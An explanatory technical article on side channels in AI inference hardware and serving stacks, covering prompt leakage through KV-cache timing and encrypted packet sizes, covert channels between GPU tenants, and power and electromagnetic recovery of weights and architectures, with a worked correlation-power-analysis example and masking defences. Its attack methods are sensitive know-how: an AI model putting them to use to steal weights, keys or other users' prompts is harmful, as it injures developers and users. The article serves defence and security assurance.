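# Side-channel protection and side-channel testing for high-value AI systems

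## What a running model leaks, and to whom

A side channel is an unintended physical or behavioural signal from a computation that carries information about its secrets. A computer's running time, power draw, memory traffic and weak radio emissions can each vary with the data it is processing. Researchers first studied the effect on encryption devices. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines the attack in terms of leakage from a cryptosystem, and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as the usual signals. The chips that run AI models produce the same kinds of signals. Side-channel protection means making those signals useless to an observer, and side-channel testing means measuring whether the protection works.

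*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives an example from elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number n. Nobody can feasibly work back from the result to n. One way to multiply goes through the binary digits of n, doubling the point for every digit and also performing an addition for every 1. If an addition draws a different amount of power from a doubling, a recording of the power shows a doubling and an addition for each 1 and only a doubling for each 0, which reveals n. Someone who can measure only the total time learns the share of 1s, which shortens a search for n but doesn't finish it. The consortium's remedy is to perform a dummy addition for every 0, so that both digits take the same power and time.

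A language-model service uses cryptographic keys to protect four other secrets. The weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) and the architecture (the type, order and size of its layers) belong to the developer, and the prompt and the answer belong to the user. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that a key is short and of fixed length, while a network may have billions of weights. A signal that leaks a few hundred bits can therefore reveal a whole key but almost nothing about the weights. Even one bit about a prompt can harm the user if it shows an observer that the model refused to answer.

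### One request, step by step

Before any request arrives, the host, an ordinary computer, copies the model's weights into the memory of an accelerator. The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the model's arithmetic. The weights travel over a link called PCIe, and someone who inserts a snooping device there can read the addresses of the transfers, according to *CloakLM* (2026). Software tends to store weights in large contiguous blocks and load them in layer order. An earlier attack called Hermes used this regularity to reconstruct both architecture and weights.

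The user's prompt arrives over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The host uses a private key to set up the connection, so the arithmetic on that key needs the same care as the multiplication by n above. The host then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the accelerator.

Before generating an answer, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. Every token attends to all the tokens before it, so a prompt of n tokens needs attention work proportional to n² (*InferScale*, 2026). Longer prompts therefore increase the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, so TTFT reveals something about prompt length. *Crossflow* (2026) includes in TTFT the wait for admission, the time in the queue, the prefill itself and any transfer of intermediate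 results to another machine, so the measure is noisy and also varies with other users' load.

Prefill leaves behind the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that spare the model from recomputing earlier text. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism), D the size of each head, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache keeps a "key" and a "value" for each token. A model on the pattern of Llama 3.1 70B has L = 80, H = 8, D = 128 and b = 2, which comes to 320 KiB per token and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. That is half the memory of an H100 GPU for a single request. Operators economise, and the economies create signals. When two prompts begin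 with the same text, the service can reuse the stored results, and the second answer starts sooner. When the cache outgrows the GPU, the service moves parts of it to host memory or to another machine, and the traffic grows with the length of the conversation.

The model then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each token requires running the model once and reading the whole cache, so the total duration reveals the answer's length. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. As *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains, the large model accepts more guesses when the text is predictable, so the pace of the output can also reveal something about its content. Every step also multiplies the weights by data from the prompt and the answer, and the power use and radio emissions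 of those multiplications vary with the numbers involved. Researchers have used these variations to recover the weights of small networks in the laboratory.

Finally the host turns tokens back into text, and even this lookup can leak: *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) concerns the reconstruction of a locally run model's output from cache traces, recordings of activity in the processor's fast memory. The text leaves under TLS, usually in small pieces as the model produces them. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation between what goes in and what comes out as

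size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

with C a small constant. The encryption hides the words and leaves their lengths and timing in view.

### Four observers

Which of these signals are dangerous depends on the observer's access. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers on AI systems by access: remote software, privileged software, digital hardware and physical hardware. For side channels, it is convenient to divide attackers slightly differently, placing network eavesdroppers alongside remote users and separating tenants on shared hardware from whoever runs the machine.

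| Observer | Signals within reach | Secrets most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user or network eavesdropper | Time to first token, pace of the answer, packet sizes and timing | Other users' prompts, topic and text of answers |
| Tenant on the same hardware | Delays in shared caches, memory and drivers | Architecture, length of prompts and answers, refusals, keys |
| Hostile operator of the machine | All of the above, plus memory-access patterns, hardware counters and system traces | All five secrets, unless the hardware shuts the operator out |
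| Someone nearby or in contact with the machine | Power draw, radio emissions, traffic on the links between chips | Weights, architecture, token counts, keys |

A remote user needs only an account to test what other customers have sent. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that the popular serving programs vLLM, SGLang and LMCache label cached text by its tokens alone and do not record whose it is. A customer can therefore send a guess and learn from the delay whether someone else has sent the same opening. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, can observe traffic without sending any requests. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing from 28 commercial models, and these could distinguish conversations about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated traffic.

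Cloud companies rent parts of one machine to different customers, so an attacker can be a tenant on the same machine as the model. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits a single GPU into isolated partitions. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) examined the GH200, a chip that joins a processor and a GPU. Its hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each block of host memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the block into GPU memory. They found that all partitions share the counters and the driver software that moves the blocks. By timing how quickly their own blocks moved, they told different language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy or better, and estimated the length of the text a neighbour's model was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average.

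An operator can ordinarily read memory directly, so does not need side channels. Hardware makers try to change that with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as providing some "level of assurance" of three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, cannot add, remove or alter that data, and cannot add, remove or alter the code. Those parties may include the operating system, the administrators, the cloud provider and anyone with physical access to the hardware. A TEE can often also supply attestation, a signed hardware report that shows a remote party which code the machine is running. The consortium says that confidentiality depends on the assumption that the owner has no exploitable side channel. The better a TEE blocks direct reading, the more an operator who wants the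 data must rely on side channels.

An attacker with physical access can measure the hardware's power draw and radio emissions. In *Kraken* (2026), by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, an antenna near a consumer GPU picked up each generated token as a separate burst, and the researchers could still detect a trace of the weights from 100 cm away through glass. They say exploitation at that distance is not yet practical. For someone who can open the server, *CloakLM* also describes dumping the GPU's memory, including the weights, which is direct data theft rather than a side channel.

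### Side channels, covert channels and copying through answers

A side channel leaks data by accident, whereas a covert channel is a hidden path that a component uses to send data on purpose. NIST's definition of *covert channel* therefore requires two cooperating entities. Both kinds of channel can use the same hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ran on a different GPU in the same server as the victim's and timed reads of its own buffer in host memory. The reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different pages of host memory, because both GPUs depend on one memory controller.

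An accomplice on the neighbouring GPU can use this as a covert channel, writing across many pages to send a 1 and pausing to send a 0, at 20 bits per second. It also works as a side channel, without an accomplice. A language model that keeps part of its data in host memory slows the reads for as long as it is generating, so the attacker can estimate the length of the answer from the duration of the slowdown. The estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals are shorter than their answers, the same measurement separated refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5. The attack is less dependable than these figures suggest, since it failed on about a third of fresh runs of the victim program, mostly because the attacker could not tell where one request ended and the next began.

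A covert channel's speed determines what it can carry. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached about 8,500 bits per second between MIG partitions. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes 0.03 seconds, while sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take about four years. Even the channel of Song and colleagues, at 20 bits per second, can send the key in 13 seconds. This is a concern for anyone protecting weights with encryption, because a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key.

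A third way to steal a model is through its ordinary answers. An attacker sends many prompts, collects the replies and either trains an imitation on them or solves for some of the parameters. Banerjee and colleagues class this as an algorithmic attack, since it uses only inputs and outputs and would work on any hardware. The defender sees every query and can limit their number or make the answers less precise, as Horvath and colleagues note, but neither measure stops an attacker from picking up the hardware's emissions with an antenna. An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, on the blog Computer Architecture Today, judges that no existing side channel can recover the weights of a large language model scalably and predictably. He expects more from side channels that reveal coarse facts, such as which weights are zero or how many bits each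 one has, which would help an attacker train a copy with the same behaviour. If he is right, a defender who tests only for exact recovery of weights will miss the leaks that are more useful to an attacker.

### Three general defences

The cleanest defence makes the signal independent of the secret. The dummy addition does this for n, but it adds work on every 0. In general, a program that hides which case it is in must do as much work every time as the most demanding case requires. Song and colleagues applied a version of this defence to their memory channel by evening out how many pages the victim touches, and an attacker who adapted to the change did no better than chance.

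Another approach adds noise to the signal or weakens it. A service can pad packets at random, a chip can run independent operations in a shuffled order, and a metal enclosure can absorb radio waves. Attackers can counter noise by averaging. If the noise is independent from one trace (a single recording) to the next, averaging N traces reduces it by a factor of √N. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 traces for each input in their long-distance experiment, which would cut such noise about 22-fold. Noise therefore increases the number of measurements an attacker needs, and whether that is enough protection depends on how many the attacker can take. McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, grouping several tokens per packet, and injecting extra packets each reduced the leak from encrypted traffic but did not eliminate it.

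The remaining option is to keep the observer away by barring other tenants from the machine, giving each customer a separate cache, or locking the room. Placing the two tenants on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal that Song and colleagues had measured. Isolation can be simple and very effective, but it costs money because the hardware can't be shared. It also does little against the operator, who decides which hardware each tenant uses.

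### What "high-assurance" means

Any vendor can list such measures, but high-assurance protection also needs evidence that it works against a stated attacker. This follows the spirit of NIST's *Security Assurance* entry, which includes a definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about security or privacy. The evidence is usually presented as an assurance case, which under NIST's *assurance case* entry must contain a top-level claim, a systematic argument, the underlying evidence and the assumptions, all explicit enough for someone else to audit. For a side channel, the claim has to specify the secret, the signals, the observer's position and the number of traces they can collect. It should also specify the attacker's resources, for which the research organisation RAND has a scale of security levels from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the top operations of the most capable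 states).

When the attacker isn't specified, people can agree that a leak exists but disagree about who should be protected from what, and measurements can't settle that disagreement. For example, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of Nazaraliyev and colleagues but said it did not consider them a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the company's fast link between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink.

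Song and colleagues found no usable leak from a production serving system, built on vLLM and LMCache, while its traffic to host memory came in bursts. This is good evidence only for that system under that traffic. Models that wrote to host memory steadily did leak, so an operator who changes how the cache spills over from the GPU needs to measure again.

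## How weights and model designs are recovered from power and radio emissions

A chip stores each bit of a number as a high voltage for 1 or a low voltage for 0. Changing a bit means charging or discharging a short length of wire, which draws current from the power supply. A bit that keeps its value draws very little, so the current at any instant depends on how many bits are changing. This current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil held against the chip can pick up, and some of the energy travels farther as radio waves. Power and electromagnetic attacks are therefore nearly the same attack with different sensors.

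To use the signal, an attacker needs a rule for predicting it, called a leakage model. Two common models use Hamming weight (HW) and Hamming distance (HD). The Hamming weight of a number is the count of 1s in its binary form, so 13 (1101) has a Hamming weight of 3. The Hamming distance between two numbers is the count of positions in which their bits differ. Overwriting 13 with 12 (1100) flips one bit, and overwriting it with 2 (0010) flips all four. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) note in *BarraCUDA* that Hamming weight usually fits a value travelling over a bus, the shared wires between parts of a chip. Hamming distance fits a register, a small store inside the processor, when a new value overwrites the old one. If the register started at zero, the two models give the same answer.

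### Correlation power analysis, with a toy example

Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses such a model to test guesses about a secret number. The attacker records the power while the chip multiplies the secret weight by an input that the attacker knows, and repeats this with many inputs. For every candidate weight, they calculate what each product would have been and how much power it should have taken. The candidate whose predictions rise and fall most closely with the measurements is probably the right one. The usual measure of closeness is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

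ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

where h is the predicted power for each input, p the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ their averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and a constant background or a change of units makes no difference to it.

Suppose the secret weight is 7 and the attacker has four candidates: 3, 5, 7 and 9. In this invented example, the chip draws a constant ten units of power, plus about one unit for each 1 in the binary form of the product of the input and the weight, plus noise. The columns under the candidates give the number of 1s in each product, called its Hamming weight. For input 9, candidate 7 gives 63, which is 111111 in binary, so the predicted Hamming weight is 6.

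| Input | Measured power | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 7 | Weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 15.8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | 14.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 14.6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with measured power | | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.95 | −0.36 |

Five measurements are enough here because the noise is small and there are only four candidates. An 8-bit weight has 256 candidates, and on a real chip millions of other bits change at the same moment, so some wrong candidates will fit a short series of measurements by chance, and more measurements are needed to rule them out.

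The toy attack also cannot distinguish a candidate of 7 from one of 14, which would have scored exactly the same because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) advise against attacking the first multiplication for reasons of this kind in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*. On their test chip, that attack failed even with a single multiplier because loading the next input dominated the signal. When they instead attacked the second step and guessed the first two weights together, they recovered both weights from about 20,000 traces.

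Later steps are available because a network layer mostly computes long weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and no chip does a long sum in one go. It keeps a running total in a register:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far has only wⱼ left to guess, and can predict the power for each guess as HD(sⱼ₋₁, sⱼ). A 3 × 3 image filter with 8-bit weights has 256⁹ (about 5 × 10²¹) possible settings, but recovering the weights one at a time takes only nine rounds of 256 guesses. The attacker must still find out the order in which the software adds the products and where in the trace each addition happens.

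### Recovering the design

Layer structure is much easier to recover than weights. A weight affects a few bits for a moment, while a layer keeps the chip busy in a characteristic way for thousands of clock cycles, so one recording can be enough to identify the structure. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022) describes an attack that recovered a network's layers and their settings from one query, using a $3 magnetic sensor on the GPU's power cable.

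In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices whose design Google keeps confidential. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface in a 10 × 10 grid for the strongest signal at its 500 MHz clock frequency, and fixed a probe there. They then worked through the victim's network one layer at a time, running layers of their own on the device and matching the resulting signals against the victim's. Earlier attacks mostly relied on a classifier trained in advance, which fails on any layer settings missing from its training data. On real image-recognition networks, including ResNet-50, they recovered the layer types, filter sizes and other settings with 99.91% accuracy. They assume the attacker can run other models on the victim's hardware and feed it inputs, which is realistic for a device that anyone can buy but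 much less so for a guarded server.

ModelSpy, presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), infers a model's design from a GPU's radio emissions without physical contact. Components such as the memory clock radiate constantly, and the strength of the radiation varies as the GPU reads and writes its memory. Different kinds of layer use memory in different patterns, so the attackers' neural network can label each moment of a radio recording with a layer type, then estimate settings such as the filter size. Radio recordings are laborious to label, so the researchers first trained this network on memory-access logs of 2,300 models from their own GPUs, then refined it with radio recordings of only 260 models. Recordings made during the attack lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

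They tested the attack on 260 further models and five types of consumer GPU, normally from 1 metre away. It labelled 97.6% of the moments correctly and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. Separate wall tests used one type of GPU and gave about 96% accuracy through glass, wood or concrete, compared with 97.1% in the open. Popular Science introduced the attack with the 97.6% figure and the remark that it works through a wall, which come from different tests. Distance reduced accuracy more than walls did, to 86.7% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres.

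Scoring each moment separately somewhat overstates the attack's accuracy, because long layers count for more than short ones. Xiao and colleagues also compared the reconstructed list of layers with the true one. The corrections needed came to 14% of the list's length on average, and to 20% for ResNet-101, a network with many layers. The attack is also less accurate when the target GPU is of a different generation from the one used for training. In that case, it labelled only 70.5% of the moments correctly.

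A recovered design must still be trained before it works as a model. When the researchers trained their reconstructed designs on the victims' training data, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, but a thief would rarely have that data. A recovered design is more immediately useful for preparing other attacks. Images that the researchers altered to fool a model of the reconstructed design also fooled the victim model. On one standard dataset, they did so about 23 percentage points more often than images prepared on a mixture of common designs. The researchers could also see attention layers in the emissions of a GPU running Llama, a family of language models. Large language models usually run on several GPUs, however, and the researchers left that case to future work.

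### Recovering weights

Lejla Batina and colleagues applied CPA to neural networks in 2019, in an attack called CSI-NN. The attack targeted microcontrollers, which are simple chips that carry out one operation after another. They used an electromagnetic probe to recover weights by CPA and to identify the activation function (the nonlinear step after each sum) from its running time. However, Kurian and colleagues list weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

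Horvath and colleagues brought the method to GPUs with BarraCUDA. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA boards meant for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks and put a probe next to capacitors on the board. They assumed that the attacker already knows the model's architecture and owns an identical board to practise on. On the practice board they could set the weights themselves, so they used a statistical test called TVLA to find where to hold the probe and when each weight affected the signal.

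The attack targeted EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, loaded with random weights. It recovered weights from one filter in each of the first two layers. The Jetson Nano used 16-bit weights, which left about 35,000 plausible values for each weight, and the attack needed up to 20 million traces. Recording them took ten days. Aligning them took another day or two, because a GPU doesn't start its threads (parallel strands of work) at the same moment each time, so the same multiplication appears at slightly different points in each trace. Each weight then took six minutes to compute. The 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano took less time, with one day of recording, one day of alignment and five minutes per weight. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

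BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of the Orin Nano. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they photographed the chip in infrared to find the Tensor Cores and held the probe over them. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, both far below the millions BarraCUDA needed. In the best example, about 10,000 traces were enough.

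This result depended on the attackers choosing the inputs. Each value they could observe combined four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker can't do this to a language model, because the first layer receives a fixed list of numbers for each token and the attacker can choose only which tokens to send.

The experiment through glass in *Kraken* shows how much difference that makes. The researchers recorded 2 million traces of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, running on an RTX 4090 gaming card with 4,000 different inputs. Every observable result combined eight weights, and the researchers assumed that seven were already known. That left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. The correct value ranked first for one of the three matrices they tried, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

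Without the seven known weights, the attacker would face eight unknown 16-bit numbers at once, or 2¹²⁸ combinations. Horvath and colleagues note that if the other seven products stay constant from trace to trace, the attacker can treat their sum as a single unknown 32-bit number, which reduces the search to at most 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, guesses per weight. But the attacker must again choose the inputs to keep seven products constant while the eighth varies. For language models, they suggest that this might require a laser to force values inside the chip, which they concede may not be very practical. The alternative is to attack the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Core, but their exact order is unclear.

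### Does parallel hardware protect itself?

A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, and their power signals may mask each other. Brosch and colleagues tested this on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) running at 1 MHz. They built a row of multipliers that receive the same input simultaneously but each use their own weight, as in many accelerators. The attacker measures the whole chip's power consumption and tries to recover the weights of one multiplier.

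In a noise-free simulation, the correct weight no longer stood out from the wrong candidates at about 15 multipliers. On the real chip, the attack failed at eight multipliers with 100,000 traces. The figure of 15 is therefore a theoretical limit under ideal conditions for the attacker, while the lower figure applies to this particular hardware.

More traces would not have rescued the simulated attack, which had no noise to average away. The difficulty is that all the multipliers work on the same input, so their power use is related. A wrong guess about one multiplier can match what its neighbours are doing, and it goes on matching them however long the attacker measures. For an attack on the eighth running total, Brosch and colleagues fitted the correlation of the correct guess with n multipliers as

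ρ(n) ≈ 0.482 e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

which levels off at 0.393 and never reaches zero. The correct guess still fits, but some wrong guesses fit better. They conclude that a design with more than 15 such multipliers doesn't need masking, which splits each secret into random shares, if the only threat is someone measuring the chip's overall power.

*Kraken* points the other way because the GPU's parallel work has a different layout. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps. In the layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. BarraCUDA had predicted the power of a single thread and treated all the others as noise. The new leakage model adds up the 16 register changes that depend on the same weight:

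P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

where each s is a running total before the instruction and s′ the same total after it. Fifteen sources of noise have become part of the signal. The layer also uses each weight again at other moments, as the filter moves across the image, and the attack that needed only 10,000 traces combined three such moments.

The two results are compatible because weights are harder to recover when many of them share one input and easier to recover when many inputs share one weight. Matrix multiplication on a GPU involves both. The sensors also differed, with the *Kraken* probe placed over one small part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues explicitly excluded such local measurements, but they say an attacker facing a larger array would need a probe that can single out 15 multipliers or fewer.

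BarraCUDA is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit of 15. Its probe on the Jetson Nano was beside the power supply and is unlikely to have isolated a few of the GPU's 128 cores, yet the attack still recovered weights, although it needed millions of traces. A likely explanation is that many of the cores were working on other inputs. Their power use would then be unrelated to the target's and would average out, and Brosch and colleagues expect more measurements to help in that case. Parallelism does protect some chips against an attacker who can reach only the power line, but it can't safely be relied on for a particular accelerator without knowing how that accelerator distributes its work. It offers little protection against anyone who can open the case. None of these weight-recovery experiments used a data-centre GPU, which has many more cores than the Jetson boards.

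### From some weights to a whole model

None of these attacks has recovered a complete large model, and the obvious reason is size. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, recovering a model with 70 billion weights would take one machine about 800,000 years, or ten thousand machines about 80 years. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues also name computing effort as the main obstacle to extracting a full model.

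Computing effort can fall quickly, though. The work in CPA grows with the number of traces, and *Kraken* needed roughly a hundredth as many as BarraCUDA. If the time per weight fell by the same factor, ten thousand machines would need less than a year. Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, also helps the attacker, because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Horvath and colleagues add that common quantisation methods scale each block of weights so that its largest weight sits at the end of the available range. An attacker who knows the block size therefore knows, before taking any measurements, that every block contains a weight at the end of the range.

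A large model's depth is probably a harder problem for the attacker than its arithmetic. CPA needs known inputs, and the attacker can calculate the inputs to the tenth layer only with the weights of the first nine. An error in an early layer therefore makes the predictions for later layers unreliable. The GPU experiments stopped at the first or second layer. They also repeated the same small computation under laboratory conditions, whereas a busy server mixes requests from many users.

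Horvath and colleagues reply that an attacker may not need to recover all the weights. Many companies start from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and adapt it with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to selected matrices, so the attacker can download the original weights and recover only the corrections. Each correction, called an adapter, is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, an adapter of rank r has r × (m + n) weights instead of m × n. With m = n = 8,192 and r = 8, that is about 131,000 instead of 67 million.

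Targeting only the adapters makes the problem much smaller, but it is still large. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, rank-8 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each of the 80 layers have about 16 million weights. At six minutes per weight, ten thousand machines would finish in a week, so computing effort is no longer the obstacle. But 16 million is still some 57,000 times the 288 weights that the *Kraken* team recovered. The adapter weights are also spread through every layer of a language model, where the attacker can't choose the inputs freely. Horvath and colleagues argue for the adapter attack but do not demonstrate it.

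The reply also does not apply to a developer who trains a model from scratch and keeps all of it secret, because the attacker has nothing to download and, as Horvath and colleagues accept, must recover every weight. Among owners of language models, this kind of attack most threatens companies whose model is valuable because of a small adapter added to a public model, especially if it runs on hardware that strangers can buy and open.

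## Masking, shuffling and other protection of the arithmetic

Correlation power analysis works because the attacker can predict numbers that the chip will compute. Masking changes those numbers at random on every run without changing the final answer, and shuffling computes them in a random order. Other methods try to make every operation draw the same power, or add noise to hide the differences. Engineers developed most of these techniques for encryption chips, and several don't suit neural networks well.

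### Splitting a number into shares

To mask a weight w, the chip draws a random number w₂ and chooses w₁ so that

w = w₁ + w₂ mod 2ᵏ

Here k is the number of bits, and "mod 2ᵏ" means that numbers wrap around to 0 after 2ᵏ − 1, as minutes do after 59. The two parts, w₁ and w₂, are called shares. A linear layer only adds up products of weights and inputs, so the chip can multiply each share by the input x separately. The results add up to the right answer because w₁x + w₂x = wx.

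Suppose k is 8, so numbers wrap around at 256, and the chip must multiply a secret weight of 77 by an input of 3. If it draws w₂ = 200, then w₁ is 77 − 200 = −123, which wraps around to 133. The products are 133 × 3 = 399, which wraps to 143, and 200 × 3 = 600, which wraps to 88. Their sum is 231, which is 77 × 3. On the next run, the chip might draw w₂ = 5. Then w₁ is 72, the products are 216 and 15, and the sum is again 231.

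w₂ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so w₁ is too, whatever the weight. An attacker who measures the power used in handling only one share therefore learns nothing about the weight, 77. A real chip carries both products through the rest of the network and combines them only at the end, because adding them at this point would produce 231, which would give the weight away.

The arithmetic must wrap around at a value larger than the true answer. With an input of 4, the true product is 308, but the chip would get 52. The exact sum of 8,192 products of unsigned 8-bit numbers can take 29 bits, so k must be at least 29 for a layer of that size. Each share of an 8-bit weight then becomes a 29-bit number. On hardware that multiplies 8-bit numbers, a program would have to split each share into four pieces, so two shares would take eight multiplications instead of one.

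A chip can mask the inputs instead of the weights. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) did this in *MaskedNet*, which they describe as the first defence of a neural network against power analysis. They split each pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r. The attacker knows the pixel but not r, so can't predict the sums inside the chip. Masking the inputs needs far less randomness than masking the weights, because a square matrix with 67 million weights has only 8,192 inputs. But the weights still move around the chip unmasked, which could help an attacker who has practised on an identical chip.

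MaskedNet also describes a problem with the wrap-around, because ordinary neural networks use signed integers wide enough never to overflow. Its network is binarised, meaning that every weight is +1 or −1 and the chip only has to add or subtract. Suppose two pixels both have a brightness of 250 and each r lies between 0 and 255. Each masked pixel a − r then lies between −5 and 250. The total is almost never negative if both weights are +1, but it is negative about half the time if one of them is −1. The sign therefore leaks information about the weights despite the masking. Dubey and colleagues protected the sign with a balanced circuit, a technique described below.

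### Why ReLU, softmax and floating-point numbers are harder

Addition works on each share separately, but most other operations don't. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Chips usually represent negative 8-bit numbers as the values 128 to 255, so 231 stands for −25 and ReLU should turn it into 0. A masked chip has only the shares, such as 143 and 88, which stand for −113 and 88. Applying ReLU to each gives 0 and 88, so the chip would get 88 instead of 0. With the other pair of shares, 216 and 15, it would get 15.

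The chip needs the sign of the sum without ever computing the sum, and it can get this by working on single bits. In Boolean masking, a secret bit b is split as b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Finding the sign of a sum means following the carries from digit to digit, and carries need AND gates. The AND of two masked bits is

(a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

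The two middle terms mix shares that the chip is supposed to keep apart. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *ModuloNET*, use a method called domain-oriented masking, which adds the same fresh random bit r to both:

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₂ ⊕ r)

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ (a₂b₁ ⊕ r)

The random bit cancels out when c₁ and c₂ are eventually combined by exclusive-or. But masking replaces one AND gate with four AND gates and four exclusive-or gates, and every use needs a new random bit.

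Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, is even harder to mask. It computes the exponential of every score and divides each one by their total. Since e^(x₁+x₂) = e^(x₁) × e^(x₂), shares that add up to a score become shares that multiply to give its exponential. The chip must convert these back to additive shares before it can compute the total, and then perform a masked division. MaskedNet avoids softmax because an image classifier can just report the class with the highest score. A language model can't avoid it, because its attention layers use softmax throughout the network.

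Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of significant digits, so they round instead of wrapping around. Suppose a chip masks a weight of 0.3 by adding 1,000 in 16-bit floating point. Near 1,000, this format can only represent multiples of 0.5, so 1,000.3 becomes 1,000.5, and removing the mask gives 0.5. A smaller mask would reduce the rounding error but hide the weight less well. Designers therefore convert the network to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a masked accelerator for fixed-point networks.

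### Glitches and attacks that combine measurements

A masking scheme can be correct on paper and still leak from a real chip, because signals reach a gate at slightly different times. If r arrives late in the formula for c₁ above, the circuit briefly computes a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂, which equals a₁b, and its power draw depends on the secret bit b. Engineers call such a momentary wrong value a glitch. Domain-oriented masking uses a register to hold back the bracketed part until r has taken effect. In another approach, threshold implementation, no part of the circuit receives all the shares of a secret. It typically needs three shares for an AND gate, while domain-oriented masking needs two.

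Even without glitches, two shares stop only an attacker who examines one point of the trace at a time. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a secret bit together and draws one unit of power for each 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, so the chip draws either 0 or 2 units. If the secret is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1, so the chip always draws 1 unit. The average is 1 either way, but the power varies from run to run only when the secret is 0, so the spread of the measurements reveals the bit. When the chip handles the shares at different moments, the attacker can take each measurement's deviation from its average and multiply the two deviations, which works equally well.

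With three shares, both the average and the spread are the same for either secret, and the attacker has to combine three points. In general, protecting against attacks that combine d points requires at least d + 1 shares. The overhead grows faster than the number of shares, because every share of one number must be multiplied by every share of the other. A masked AND gate therefore computes (d + 1)² products, which is 4, 9 and 16 for d = 1, 2 and 3. Under domain-oriented masking, it also needs 1, 3 and 6 fresh random bits, respectively.

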